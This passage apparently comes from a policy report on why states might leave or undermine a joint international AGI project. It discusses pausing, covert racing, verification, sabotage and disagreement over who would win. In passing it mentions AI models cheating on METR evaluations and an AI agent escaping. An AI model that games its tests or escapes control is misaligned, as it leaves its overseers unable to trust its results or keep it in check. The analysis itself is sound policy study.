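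Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, and suggest only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. They note that pacing would be easier for firms that also counted the harm a disaster would do to society. A government might count more of that harm than a company would, but it might also care more about its lead over a rival.

### Progress that partners can't see

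AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay, during which a rival can't see a new model and the model produces neither profits nor risk. A firm that starts racing in secret builds up a lead during the delay. Its rival can respond by racing too, but can't close the gap, because both firms are then moving at maximum speed.

How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous a race would be. Suppose the yearly risk is constant once capability passes the threshold, and firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year. With the same numbers as before, pacing survives a delay of up to about 8 months if the risk is 5.5 percent, 17 months if it is 6 percent, and more than five years if it is 8 percent. At 10 percent or above, it survives any delay. Below 5 percent, it fails even with no delay.

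Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal research. A joint project would need such evaluators in its members' national laboratories, because scientists from several countries working in the shared laboratory would see the project's work but not what a member was training at home.

A race is also harder to stop when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit, because the first to stop knows its rival will follow. If the news takes too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster news isn't always better. If a firm suspects its rival may never stop, quick news reduces what it loses by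 waiting to see whether the rival stops first.

### Computing power that keeps growing

A member that breaks no rules can also become better able to leave. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Neither advances, but each one's computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of pausing it would take 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap hadn't changed.

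In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race, so a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. As the time available to catch a cheater shrinks from 12 months to 5.7, inspectors must work about twice as fast to keep that chance at 32 percent. At Gan's assumed monitoring costs, the countries would no longer be willing to pay for monitoring after about 19 months. Halving the costs extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling them prevents it from starting.

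The threat of retaliation also has to be credible. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the AI scenario the model draws on, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, because a race would be too dangerous. After six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable and the threat becomes credible, but the agreement then lasts only until about month 10.

Gan presents these dates as illustrations, and no evidence supports the payoffs behind them. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success. But in Gan's main calibration, a follower that overtakes during the pause still loses the race to build the most advanced systems once the leader resumes work on schedule. The breakout would be justified only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example for an attack.

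### Preparing to leave a shared project

In all these models, each side already has its own program and breaks the agreement by speeding it up. A member of a joint project may have no program of its own, so it would have to build one before it could race. Its former partners would continue the project while it hired staff and built data centres.

The time a leaver needs to set up can reverse the effect of nearness to AGI. Suppose a leaver takes all the project's knowledge with it, needs six months to set up, and then works 25 percent faster than the project. It finishes first only if the project still has more than 30 months to go, so a member that waits until AGI is a year away can no longer win by leaving. But if it has secretly done all but one month of the preparation, it can leave with just over five months to go and still finish first. Secret preparation therefore makes exit possible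 at the stage when it is most tempting in Abraham and colleagues' model.

Members could make some preparations openly. If a treaty restricted only large training runs, they could build data centres for commercial use and train engineers who could later work on a national program. An illegal training run would be harder to explain, and so would the chips for it if the treaty required members to declare them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses inspections for undeclared clusters of AI chips, including checks for hidden rooms in data centres. Inspectors would struggle if a country spread its training over many small sites, but whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still expose the training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to verify compliance and gives covert projects their own category.

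A joint project may also make its members more equal. If all of them can use its models, a member that leaves starts level with its former partners rather than six months behind. Gan finds that agreements between equals are harder to sustain, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. In Gan's example, an agreement between equals lasts about 12 months if a country needs a 12-month lead to dominate, and never starts if a six-month lead is enough. This is less of a problem for a joint project than for a pause, because a secret program would have to outpace the project, not just overtake a rival that had stopped. The project could also keep members from starting level by withholding complete copies of its models, as Forethought proposes to do by splitting up the weights, but its scientists would still take home what they had learned.

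## Why might a state that is falling behind gamble on going alone?

A state that is behind usually has less to gain from a race than the front-runner does. In the worked example, it would have only a 30 percent chance of winning and would much rather keep an equal stake in the joint project. It might still leave if its leader needed a victory to stay in power, or if the front-runner's caution gave it a better chance of winning.

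### Gambling for resurrection

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, studied how a public can control a chief executive who knows far more than it does about a foreign war. The public can't tell whether fighting was a sensible decision, so it judges by the result and removes leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it removes some good leaders who were unlucky. It also gives a losing leader a reason to fight on when a well-informed public would stop, because stopping means certain removal and a lucky turn might save the leader. Downs and Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection".

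A political leader could face the same choice over AGI. Suppose the stake of a state that is falling behind in the joint project is worth 0.25, but its leader will lose power unless the state gets at least 0.3. A solo program has a 15 percent chance of winning everything and otherwise brings nothing.

| | The country expects | The leader's chance of staying in power |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the project | 0.25 | 0% |
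| Leave and race | 0.15 | 15% |

The country does better by staying in the project, but a leader who cares only about power will leave. A leader who also cares about the country will leave if they value keeping power at more than about two-thirds of what outright victory is worth to the country.

A small change in the stake can decide whether a state gambles on going alone. Raising the stake from 0.25 to 0.29 would not change the decision of a leader who cares only about power, but raising it to 0.30 would remove any reason to gamble. Cutting a struggling member's stake from 0.31 to 0.29 could make it leave the project.

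Such a leader is also hard to deter with the risk of losing control. Defeat and disaster would both end their rule, so a worse disaster (a higher C) would not change their choice.

Fewer leaders have reason to gamble when the payoff is years away. A leader who faces an election next year gains little from a program that might succeed in five years, unless voters like the program itself. An autocrat may be able to wait longer, and one who expects prison or death after losing power has more reason to try a program that is unlikely to succeed.

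### Do leaders really prolong losing wars?

The evidence comes from wars and is mixed. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) compared leaders who were "culpable" for a war with leaders who weren't. A culpable leader either held office when the war began or took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Culpable leaders were more likely to achieve a favourable outcome. This fits the idea that they refuse to settle for a loss, but leaders may also tend to start wars they expect to win.

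Prorok (2018) applied the idea to civil wars. Leaders who are responsible for their side's involvement expect worse punishment if they do badly, so they should be less willing to stop fighting, especially if they are rebels or rulers in a precarious position. Data on a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010 support this prediction. But Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) studied interstate wars that ended in defeat and concluded that leaders don't necessarily have to keep fighting to escape punishment at home.

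All these leaders were already at war, whereas a member of a joint project has not yet started to race. If the member's public punishes leaders who lose, its leader has a reason not to start. Once the leader has left the project, fear of that punishment makes it hard to return, even if the solo program is failing. Gambling for resurrection is therefore a better explanation of why a state might keep racing than of why it would leave. The exception is a leader whose public already sees the state's place in the project as a defeat.

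If Croco's definition of culpability applies to leaving a joint AGI project, a successor from the leader's own party would share the blame for the decision. Replacing the leader therefore might not end the gamble, and the state might not try to rejoin until the opposition took power.

### When the front-runner holds back

A state that is behind can also have good reason to race even if its leader's job is safe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution (s = 1). A state that races skips precautions, which adds 0.15 to its capability but creates a 15 percent chance that its system causes a disaster if it wins (s = 0.85).

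The chance of winning depends on the front-runner's lead, Δ. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Here σ measures technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the more the result depends on luck. With σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives the front-runner a 73 percent chance of winning, close to the 70 percent in the worked example.

Suppose a state expects its rival to pause. If it races too, its chance of winning rises from P to some higher value P_R, but a disaster now follows 15 percent of its victories. Each disaster turns a payoff of 1 into −C. Racing therefore pays if

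W × (P_R − P) > 0.15 × P_R × (1 + C).

For two equal states with W = 1, racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, so each will pause only if C is above 1.59. The table lists this threshold for other cases.

| Lead, Δ | Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | Front-runner pauses if C is above | Laggard pauses if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
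| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | always pauses | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.19 |

A lead of 0.1 makes the front-runner much more willing to pause and the laggard much less willing. Racing while the other pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent, and the front-runner's from 73 to 92 percent. The laggard therefore gains more from racing, and it also causes fewer disasters because it wins less often.

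More uncertainty makes the laggard more willing to pause. When luck matters more, the laggard has a 38 percent chance of winning without racing, and cutting corners raises that only to 56 percent. One might expect the opposite from gambling for resurrection, in which a desperate leader welcomes luck.

#### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds":

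- In **Safe Harmony**, both states pause.
- In **Trust**, each state pauses if it expects the other to, but both race if they expect a race.
- In **Preemption**, both states race.
- In **Subversion**, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion requires a fairly large lead. At Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the front-runner would like both sides to pause, but if the laggard races, the front-runner does better by racing too. The laggard's expected payoff is then −0.07, compared with 0.27 if both had paused, so a laggard that foresaw this reaction would not break the pause openly. But if it could race in secret while the front-runner kept pausing, its expected payoff would be 0.34.

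At Δ = 0.2, secrecy is no longer necessary. The outcome depends on C as follows, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Cost of losing control, C | Front-runner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | races | races |
| 1.35 to 3.56 | pauses | races |
| Above 3.56 | pauses | pauses |

With C = 2 again, the laggard wins only 12 percent of the time if both states pause. Racing alone raises its chance to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, even after accounting for the risk of disaster. The front-runner's payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.51. The front-runner still doesn't join the race, because that would reduce its payoff further, to 0.45.

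The bet is a good one for this lagging country, unlike a leader's gamble for resurrection, so replacing its leader with someone less desperate would not prevent it from going alone.

#### Does growing fear of AI help?

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, which could make a mutual pause more likely. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed that November. They also cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

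But in their model, fear changes the front-runner's behaviour first. At Δ = 0.2, as C rises from 1 to 2, the front-runner stops racing while the laggard continues. Much of their evidence also comes from the United States, the likely front-runner, so it is of little help in judging whether a laggard is frightened enough to pause.

The model also assumes that both states assign the same cost to losing control. At Δ = 0.1 and C = 3, a mutual pause is stable. If the laggard's leader assigned half that cost, perhaps because defeat would end their rule anyway, the laggard would race.

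#### A pause is not a joint project

In this model, one state eventually wins even if both pause, and when W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A state that is behind and pauses therefore agrees to a careful race that it will probably lose. A joint project could offer it a guaranteed stake.

The model also leaves out the cost of racing, so it implies that a laggard would race however far behind it was, if C were low enough. Suppose racing costs the laggard 0.05, as a solo program does in the worked example, and C = 2. The laggard then gains by racing against a paused front-runner only if it is less than about 0.31 behind, and the front-runner pauses only if it is more than about 0.17 ahead. Subversion is therefore a danger only when the gap is between these two values, where the laggard would win between 4 and 15 percent of the time if neither side raced.

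### What else could a laggard do?

A laggard that is 0.2 behind expects about 0.16 from racing alone, after subtracting the 0.05. A stake of 0.16 in a joint project as safe as a pause would be worth the same. If the project had a 5 percent risk of disaster, the stake would have to be about 0.27 to match racing alone, because the laggard would also bear that risk. Both stakes assume that the other members stay careful after the laggard leaves. If they raced too, the laggard would expect about −0.25 from leaving, so a much smaller stake would keep it in.

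A state that is falling behind could also wait and steal a copy of the leader's system, which would cost less than racing if the leader couldn't protect it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a thief would still need the skill to use and improve a stolen model.

#### Sabotage

A state that is falling behind could also try to stop the leader from finishing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a system in which rivals would carry out preventive sabotage against any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance. The name echoes mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

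The threat of sabotage could help hold a joint project together. In the worked example with W = 1 and C = 0, the front-runner leaves only if its chance of winning is above 62 percent. If its former partners could wreck its program one time in eight, its chance would fall from 70 to 61 percent and it would stay. A laggard could also be deterred from leaving, since the other members could sabotage its program too.

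The threat is hard to make work. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish. A laggard might therefore expect to get away with sabotage, even against a project that had not provoked it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* opposes basing stability on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Mueller also lists rewards, such as transparency and shared technology, as a way to avert attacks, along with stronger defences and threats of retaliation. A joint project would offer such rewards, and a trailing state with a valuable stake in it could lose that stake by attacking.

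#### Preventive war

Some states that feared being overtaken have started wars while they still had a chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state falling behind on AGI would do the same. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and it is hard to imagine either country risking that over an activity that looks harmless.

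The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if a rival were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also warn that a race could worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Weaker states that are falling behind, they add, might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

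Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, the state that is behind is more likely to be attacked than to attack, and a state that leaves the project late should also worry that the project will finish first and use force to stop that state from catching up.

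### Which laggards have the most to gain by staying?

A state with almost no chance of winning has little reason to leave, even if its stake is small. Suppose a stake is worth 0.02, roughly the average equity of the smaller founders in Forethought's plan. With W = 1, C = 0 and the worked example's other numbers, leaving is better than staying only if the state's chance of winning is above 8 percent. A state with a 15 percent chance would leave unless its stake were worth at least 0.08. Whether any of the smaller founders has such a chance depends on its chips, talent and money.

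The lagging states with the most to gain from a joint project are those that are unlikely to win a race and expect harsh treatment from the winner. Few states may meet both conditions. China has more to fear from an American victory than Canada does, but it also has a better chance of winning. The lagging state that most needs protection from defeat may therefore also be the most tempted to race alone.

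How a state's stake looks at home also matters. A leader in political trouble may get little credit for a share of future profits, but more for a new data centre or early access to useful medical tools. Providing some benefits early could make it safer for that leader to stay in the project, even if the total value of the stake were the same.

### Has any state behaved like this?

No joint AGI project exists, so there is no direct test of whether a state that is falling behind would leave one. China is the most important state that is behind. Rendall and colleagues see public restraint in its behaviour, and this looks more like the restraint of a state hoping to catch up gradually, or to slow the leader down, than the behaviour of a state gambling out of desperation.

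Critics of a pause point instead to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited a plan for superintelligence announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is weak evidence that the Chinese government is gambling on a long shot, because the plan belongs to a company and much of the computing power could earn money from ordinary customers even if superintelligence never arrived.

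The European Future AI Initiative isn't a good example of this gamble either, because its founders are sharing the cost and didn't give up a stake in a larger project to build it.

A clearer case would be a leader who was in danger at home, turned down a reasonable share and committed scarce resources to a program that would probably fail. Outsiders might find such a case hard to recognise, because a state racing in secret would want to look cautious in public. China's public restraint therefore can't show whether it is racing.

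## What if members disagree about who would win?

In the worked example, both members accepted that the front-runner had a 70 percent chance of winning. Real governments would each have to estimate the odds themselves, and two of them could both expect to win.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines how disagreement about who would win can lead to war. Fighting a war hurts both sides, so two states that agree on the odds should prefer a settlement that reflects them. In Fearon's example, two states can either divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

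### How much disagreement can a project absorb?

The same arithmetic applies to leaving a joint project. Take two members with W = 1, no risk of disaster and a solo cost of 0.05 each. A member that thinks its chance of winning is p expects p − 0.05 from leaving, so it needs a stake of at least that much to stay. The project is worth 1 in total.

| Each member's estimate of its own chance | Stakes they need | Left over |
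|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.55 and 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.55 and 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 40% and 40% | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.30 |

If two members each think they have a 60 percent chance of winning, they need a total of 1.10 to stay, which is more than the project can give them. At least one will want to leave, however they divide it. Members who both underestimate their chances are easier to satisfy than members who know the true odds.

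If the members put their own chances at p₁ and p₂ and their solo costs are k₁ and k₂, some split will keep both of them in as long as

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)·W ≤ k₁ + k₂.

The bracket measures how far the sum of the two estimates exceeds the correct total of 100 percent. The more a victory matters, the smaller the excess the project can absorb. With W = 1, it can absorb 10 percentage points. With W = 0.4, it can absorb 25, so two members who each expected to win 60 percent of the time could both stay.

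A safer project can also hold together despite more disagreement. With W = 1, C = 0 and the worked example's disaster risks of 15 percent in a race and 5 percent in the project, two members who each claim a 60 percent chance of winning would both accept an equal stake, because staying is worth 0.475 to each and leaving is worth 0.46. This holds only if they agree about the risks.

### Why don't they settle on one estimate?

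Fearon considers three reasons why two governments might disagree about their chances in a war. They might believe their own patriotic rhetoric. They might have the same facts but reason differently about a very complicated question. Or each might know something the other doesn't. Fearon counts only the last reason as fully rational, because fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate.

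A race to AGI is complex enough that members with no secrets from each other could still disagree about who would win, and that alone could break up a joint project. Suppose two members know that they have 60 and 40 percent of the resources. The stronger one thinks the race would be very decisive (r = 3 in Tullock's formula) and puts its own chance at 77 percent. The weaker one thinks luck would matter more (r = 0.5) and puts its own chance at 45 percent. Their estimates add up to 122 percent, so with the numbers in the table, no split would keep both in the project. If they swapped opinions about luck, their estimates would total only 78 percent, and they would have plenty of room to agree.

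Fearon argues that two sides may not share their private information, even though sharing it could help them avoid a damaging mistake, because each also wants good terms. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide its strength because a rival that knew its plans could counter them. A member of a joint project has similar reasons to overstate what it could do alone, to demand a larger stake, or to understate it, to protect a secret program.

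Governments know this about each other, so they discount what they hear. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

Claims are more convincing when they are backed by expensive actions, such as a state mobilising troops in a crisis. A member of a joint project could build a data centre at home large enough for a solo program. This would show its partners that its threat to leave was serious, but it would also make leaving easier.

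Some game theorists doubt that mutual optimism could lead rational states to fight. They argue that if a state can still settle and sees that its rival would rather fight, it should become less confident, because the rival may know something it doesn't. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) replied that this criticism targets an informal version of the argument, and that existing incomplete-information models explain how mutual optimism can cause war. The criticism is also weaker for a joint project, because one member can end the cooperation alone. If it leaves secretly, its partners get no chance to show how confident they are.

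But disagreement doesn't make a breakup certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Bias or secrets?

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how hard it can be to tell overconfidence from a lack of information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150 percent. Fearon traces much of the disagreement to things that only Japan knew. Its spies had given it a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Russia would not have believed Japanese boasts, and explaining Japan's plan in full could have ruined it.

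A 2023 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, blames Russian overconfidence instead. It notes that Japan had the better navy and an army three times as large, and it finds the same overconfidence in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If Russia could see those numbers, Japanese secrecy can't be the whole explanation. But most other Europeans also expected Russia to win, and pride gave them no reason to overrate the Russian army. The main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and knew its forces better.

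There is stronger evidence that officials are too sure of their judgements in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College, analyses 60,000 judgements by about 1,900 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). The officials were especially prone to judging false statements to be true. The sample gives no direct evidence about Chinese officials.

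Overconfidence makes a project impossible to divide only when each member overrates its own chance of winning. Suppose two members are too certain about who would win, and both give the front-runner a 90 percent chance when its real chance is 60 percent. Their estimates of their own chances still add up to 100 percent, so stakes of 0.90 and 0.10 would keep both of them in.

*Fortune Favours the Bold* describes a large psychological literature in which most people exaggerate their own capabilities, their control over events and their safety from harm. The bias seems even stronger in groups and states. In the paper's own simulation of conflict between states, overconfidence can be an advantage in war, which might help explain why it persists. Friedman's results are more encouraging, since two minutes of training noticeably improved the officials' answers. But it is easier to admit doubt in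 a survey than in a cabinet meeting where ministers have already promised victory.

Secrecy can also make a state underrate itself. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the American "missile gap" scare as an example. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States discovered its mistake in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

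Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the false belief drove a dangerous American buildup, but the belief can explain only the beginning of that buildup. After the United States learned that it was ahead, its missile force grew from 40 to more than 1,000 by 1965.

A joint project could hold together for a while because a member underestimates its chance of winning. Suppose a member has a 70 percent chance of winning but thinks its chance is 40 percent. With a solo cost of 0.05, it would accept a stake of 0.35. Once it learned its real chance, it would need 0.65 to stay.

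### When does knowing more make a race safer?

If a project breaks up, what the former members know about each other also affects how recklessly they race. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information could increase the danger, but they assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to that model and found that more information can also make a race safer.

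As in the original model, each state gives up an amount s of its score for safety, and s is also the chance that its system works safely if it wins. Capabilities range from 0 to μ. A logistic curve turns the gap between the two scores into a chance of winning, and m measures how decisive that gap is.

Suppose enmity is at its maximum, so the loser gets nothing, and the two states know that they are equally capable. Each wins half the time, so a small increase in s raises its chance of a safe victory by half that increase. But the same increase also lowers its chance of winning, by m/4 times as much, and losing costs it s. The gain and the loss balance when

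½ = s·m/4, which means s = 2/m.

At m = 10, each state chooses s = 0.2 and the winner causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. At m = 2 or below, both states take every precaution, because skipping precautions would hardly improve their chances of winning.

The table gives the probability of disaster when the states know other things. The last row assumes that μ = 1.

| What both states know | m = 4 | m = 10 |
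|---|---|---|
| They are equally capable | 50% | 80% |
| One is ahead by 0.3 | 46% | 71% |
| One is ahead by 0.6 | 35% | 51% |
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 25% | 42% |

States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut their precautions to get ahead.

In the remaining case, private knowledge, each state knows only its own capability. The danger then comes mainly from weak states, which suspect that they are behind, take risks to catch up and sometimes win. As luck becomes more important, closely matched states that know each other's capabilities become careful much faster than weak states that are guessing. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than private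 knowledge.

The paper compares this with several historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own delayed program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and provoked no such race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit the paper's categories and differ in many other ways.

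States can also be wrong about who is ahead. Suppose two equally capable states have m = 10 and maximum enmity. If each thinks it is 0.3 ahead, and thinks its rival agrees, each chooses s = 0.35 and the probability of disaster is 65 percent. If each thinks it is 0.3 behind, the probability is 86 percent. Mutual optimism makes a joint project harder to hold together, but the race that follows is less dangerous than it would be under mutual pessimism.

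Members also have a reason to stay if a race would be very dangerous. If two equal members know that they are equal and m = 10, each expects 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from a race, or 0.05 after paying for a solo program, compared with 0.5 from an equal share of a safe project. Openness would make a breakup very dangerous, and that danger could help hold the project together, but only if leaders foresee how recklessly they and their rivals would behave.

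The best time for openness may be early. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so an extra dollar of research had no predictable effect on who would succeed. Scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and secrecy and spending rose. If AGI development follows the same path, m will rise as the goal gets closer, and learning that a rival is equally far along will become more dangerous.

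### Why is AI capability so hard to compare?

AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, unlike missile silos, which spy satellites can photograph. They describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often off target, and cite work by Andrew Bean and colleagues on whether benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, measure what their designers intend. Different governments could draw different conclusions about the balance of power from the same results.

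The most capable model may be one that nobody outside the company that built it has tested. A state that compares released models will then underrate a rival whose best model is unreleased. The rival's own government may not know much more if the company keeps its results to itself.

Even a careful test of a single model can give very different results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If time horizons doubled every four months, that range would correspond to about a year and a half of progress, three times the six-month lead between the two states in Gan's example. Two governments that scored cheating differently could easily disagree about who was ahead.

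Both scores are defensible. A model that cheats on a test may be unable to do the task, so counting the attempt as a success could exaggerate the model's usefulness. But cheating may also take real skill, and a government worried about hacking would want to know about it.

The United States and China also seem to define success differently. The Associated Press reports that American companies are pursuing the most advanced systems with powerful chips and large data centres, while China wants cheap open models that the whole world will use. President Trump claimed in September 2026 that "We are leading China, and all others". If Chinese officials give more weight to adoption, they could accept every American test score and still think their country was doing well.

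A small disagreement would be enough to rule out a joint project between Washington and Beijing. Chris McGuire thinks Beijing is close enough to believe it can catch up. Suppose Beijing put its own chance of winning at 40 percent and Washington put its own at 75 percent. With W = 1, no disaster risk and solo costs of 0.05 each, no division would satisfy both.

A state may not know its own position either. Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival's cyberattack could compromise a state without its knowledge. Its leaders would then enter a confrontation with a plan their opponent already knew how to defeat.

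### Would working together correct these mistakes?

A joint project would reduce the guesswork. Its members could test the same models and agree in advance how to score cheating. Their scientists would also learn how good their partners' people were, much as Britain learned more about Japan's forces than other European powers did.

Besides the quality of the shared system, the winner after a breakup would depend on how many scientists followed each government out of the project, how many chips that government could use, and how much it had already prepared. Sharing a system would end secrecy about models, but partners would see little of these other factors, and each member would have reasons to mislead the rest. A member that wanted a larger stake would exaggerate its ability to go alone, while one that was preparing to leave would play it down.

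Accurate information could cause a breakup if the shares are fixed. Suppose two members hold equal stakes because both think the odds are even. Joint testing then convinces them that one has a 70 percent chance of winning alone. With W = 1, no disaster risk and solo costs of 0.05, they now need stakes of at least 0.65 and 0.25 to stay. A new division could satisfy both, but the stronger member's share is fixed at 0.5, so it would expect to do better by leaving.

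Perfect information would also not solve the other problem Fearon identifies, that states may be unable to commit to a deal. A member can agree completely about today's odds and still break its promise when it becomes stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

Sharing knowledge can also be part of the deal itself. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact may be hard to negotiate if both states think they are the leader, and each may most want to hide the evidence that would show who is ahead.

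The United States and China already face a small version of this difficulty. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that their planned channel for reporting AI incidents could stay useful when tensions rise, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An honest report of how an AI agent escaped would help the other country prevent a similar accident, but it could also reveal what the agent could do.

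## Which states could run a frontier AI program alone?

A solo frontier AI program needs advanced chips, data centres with enough electricity, researchers, money, and a government that can direct the companies that own most of the other resources. Governments can count much of this, even if they disagree about who would win a race.

How much of each a state needs depends on its aim. The easiest aim is to train one model close to the best of its day. Staying at the frontier is harder, because each new generation needs a bigger cluster. The third aim, winning, requires a high enough chance of building AGI first to make leaving the joint project worthwhile. In the worked example with W = 1 and C = 0, the required chance is 62 percent for a member with an equal stake and 8 percent for one with a 2 percent stake.

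A state that could train a competitive model but not win the race can still threaten to leave the joint project. Its partners might take the threat seriously, because one more hurried program raises the risk of disaster for everyone. But leaving would usually make the state itself worse off.

### What a solo program needs

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, up 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, should have about 1.2 million. That figure is inferred from two publications by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. *Huawei Horinger* credits Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, and *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the site has 7 percent of Colossus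 2's capacity. At about $40,000 for each Nvidia B300, the price Epoch AI gives, the chips for a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost at least $12 billion.

Forethought's treaty would start to require permission for training runs at 10^27 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, Colossus 2 could finish a run of that size in 25 days and Horinger in about a year. Renting H100s for the run at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost a state about $1.4 billion, which most rich countries could afford once.

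Few states could afford to keep up with the frontier alone. Matching 3.3-fold annual growth for three years would take 36 times as much computing power, although cheaper chips would offset some of the cost. Forethought projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, nearly a third of France's annual output. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies will spend $764 billion in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's major companies.

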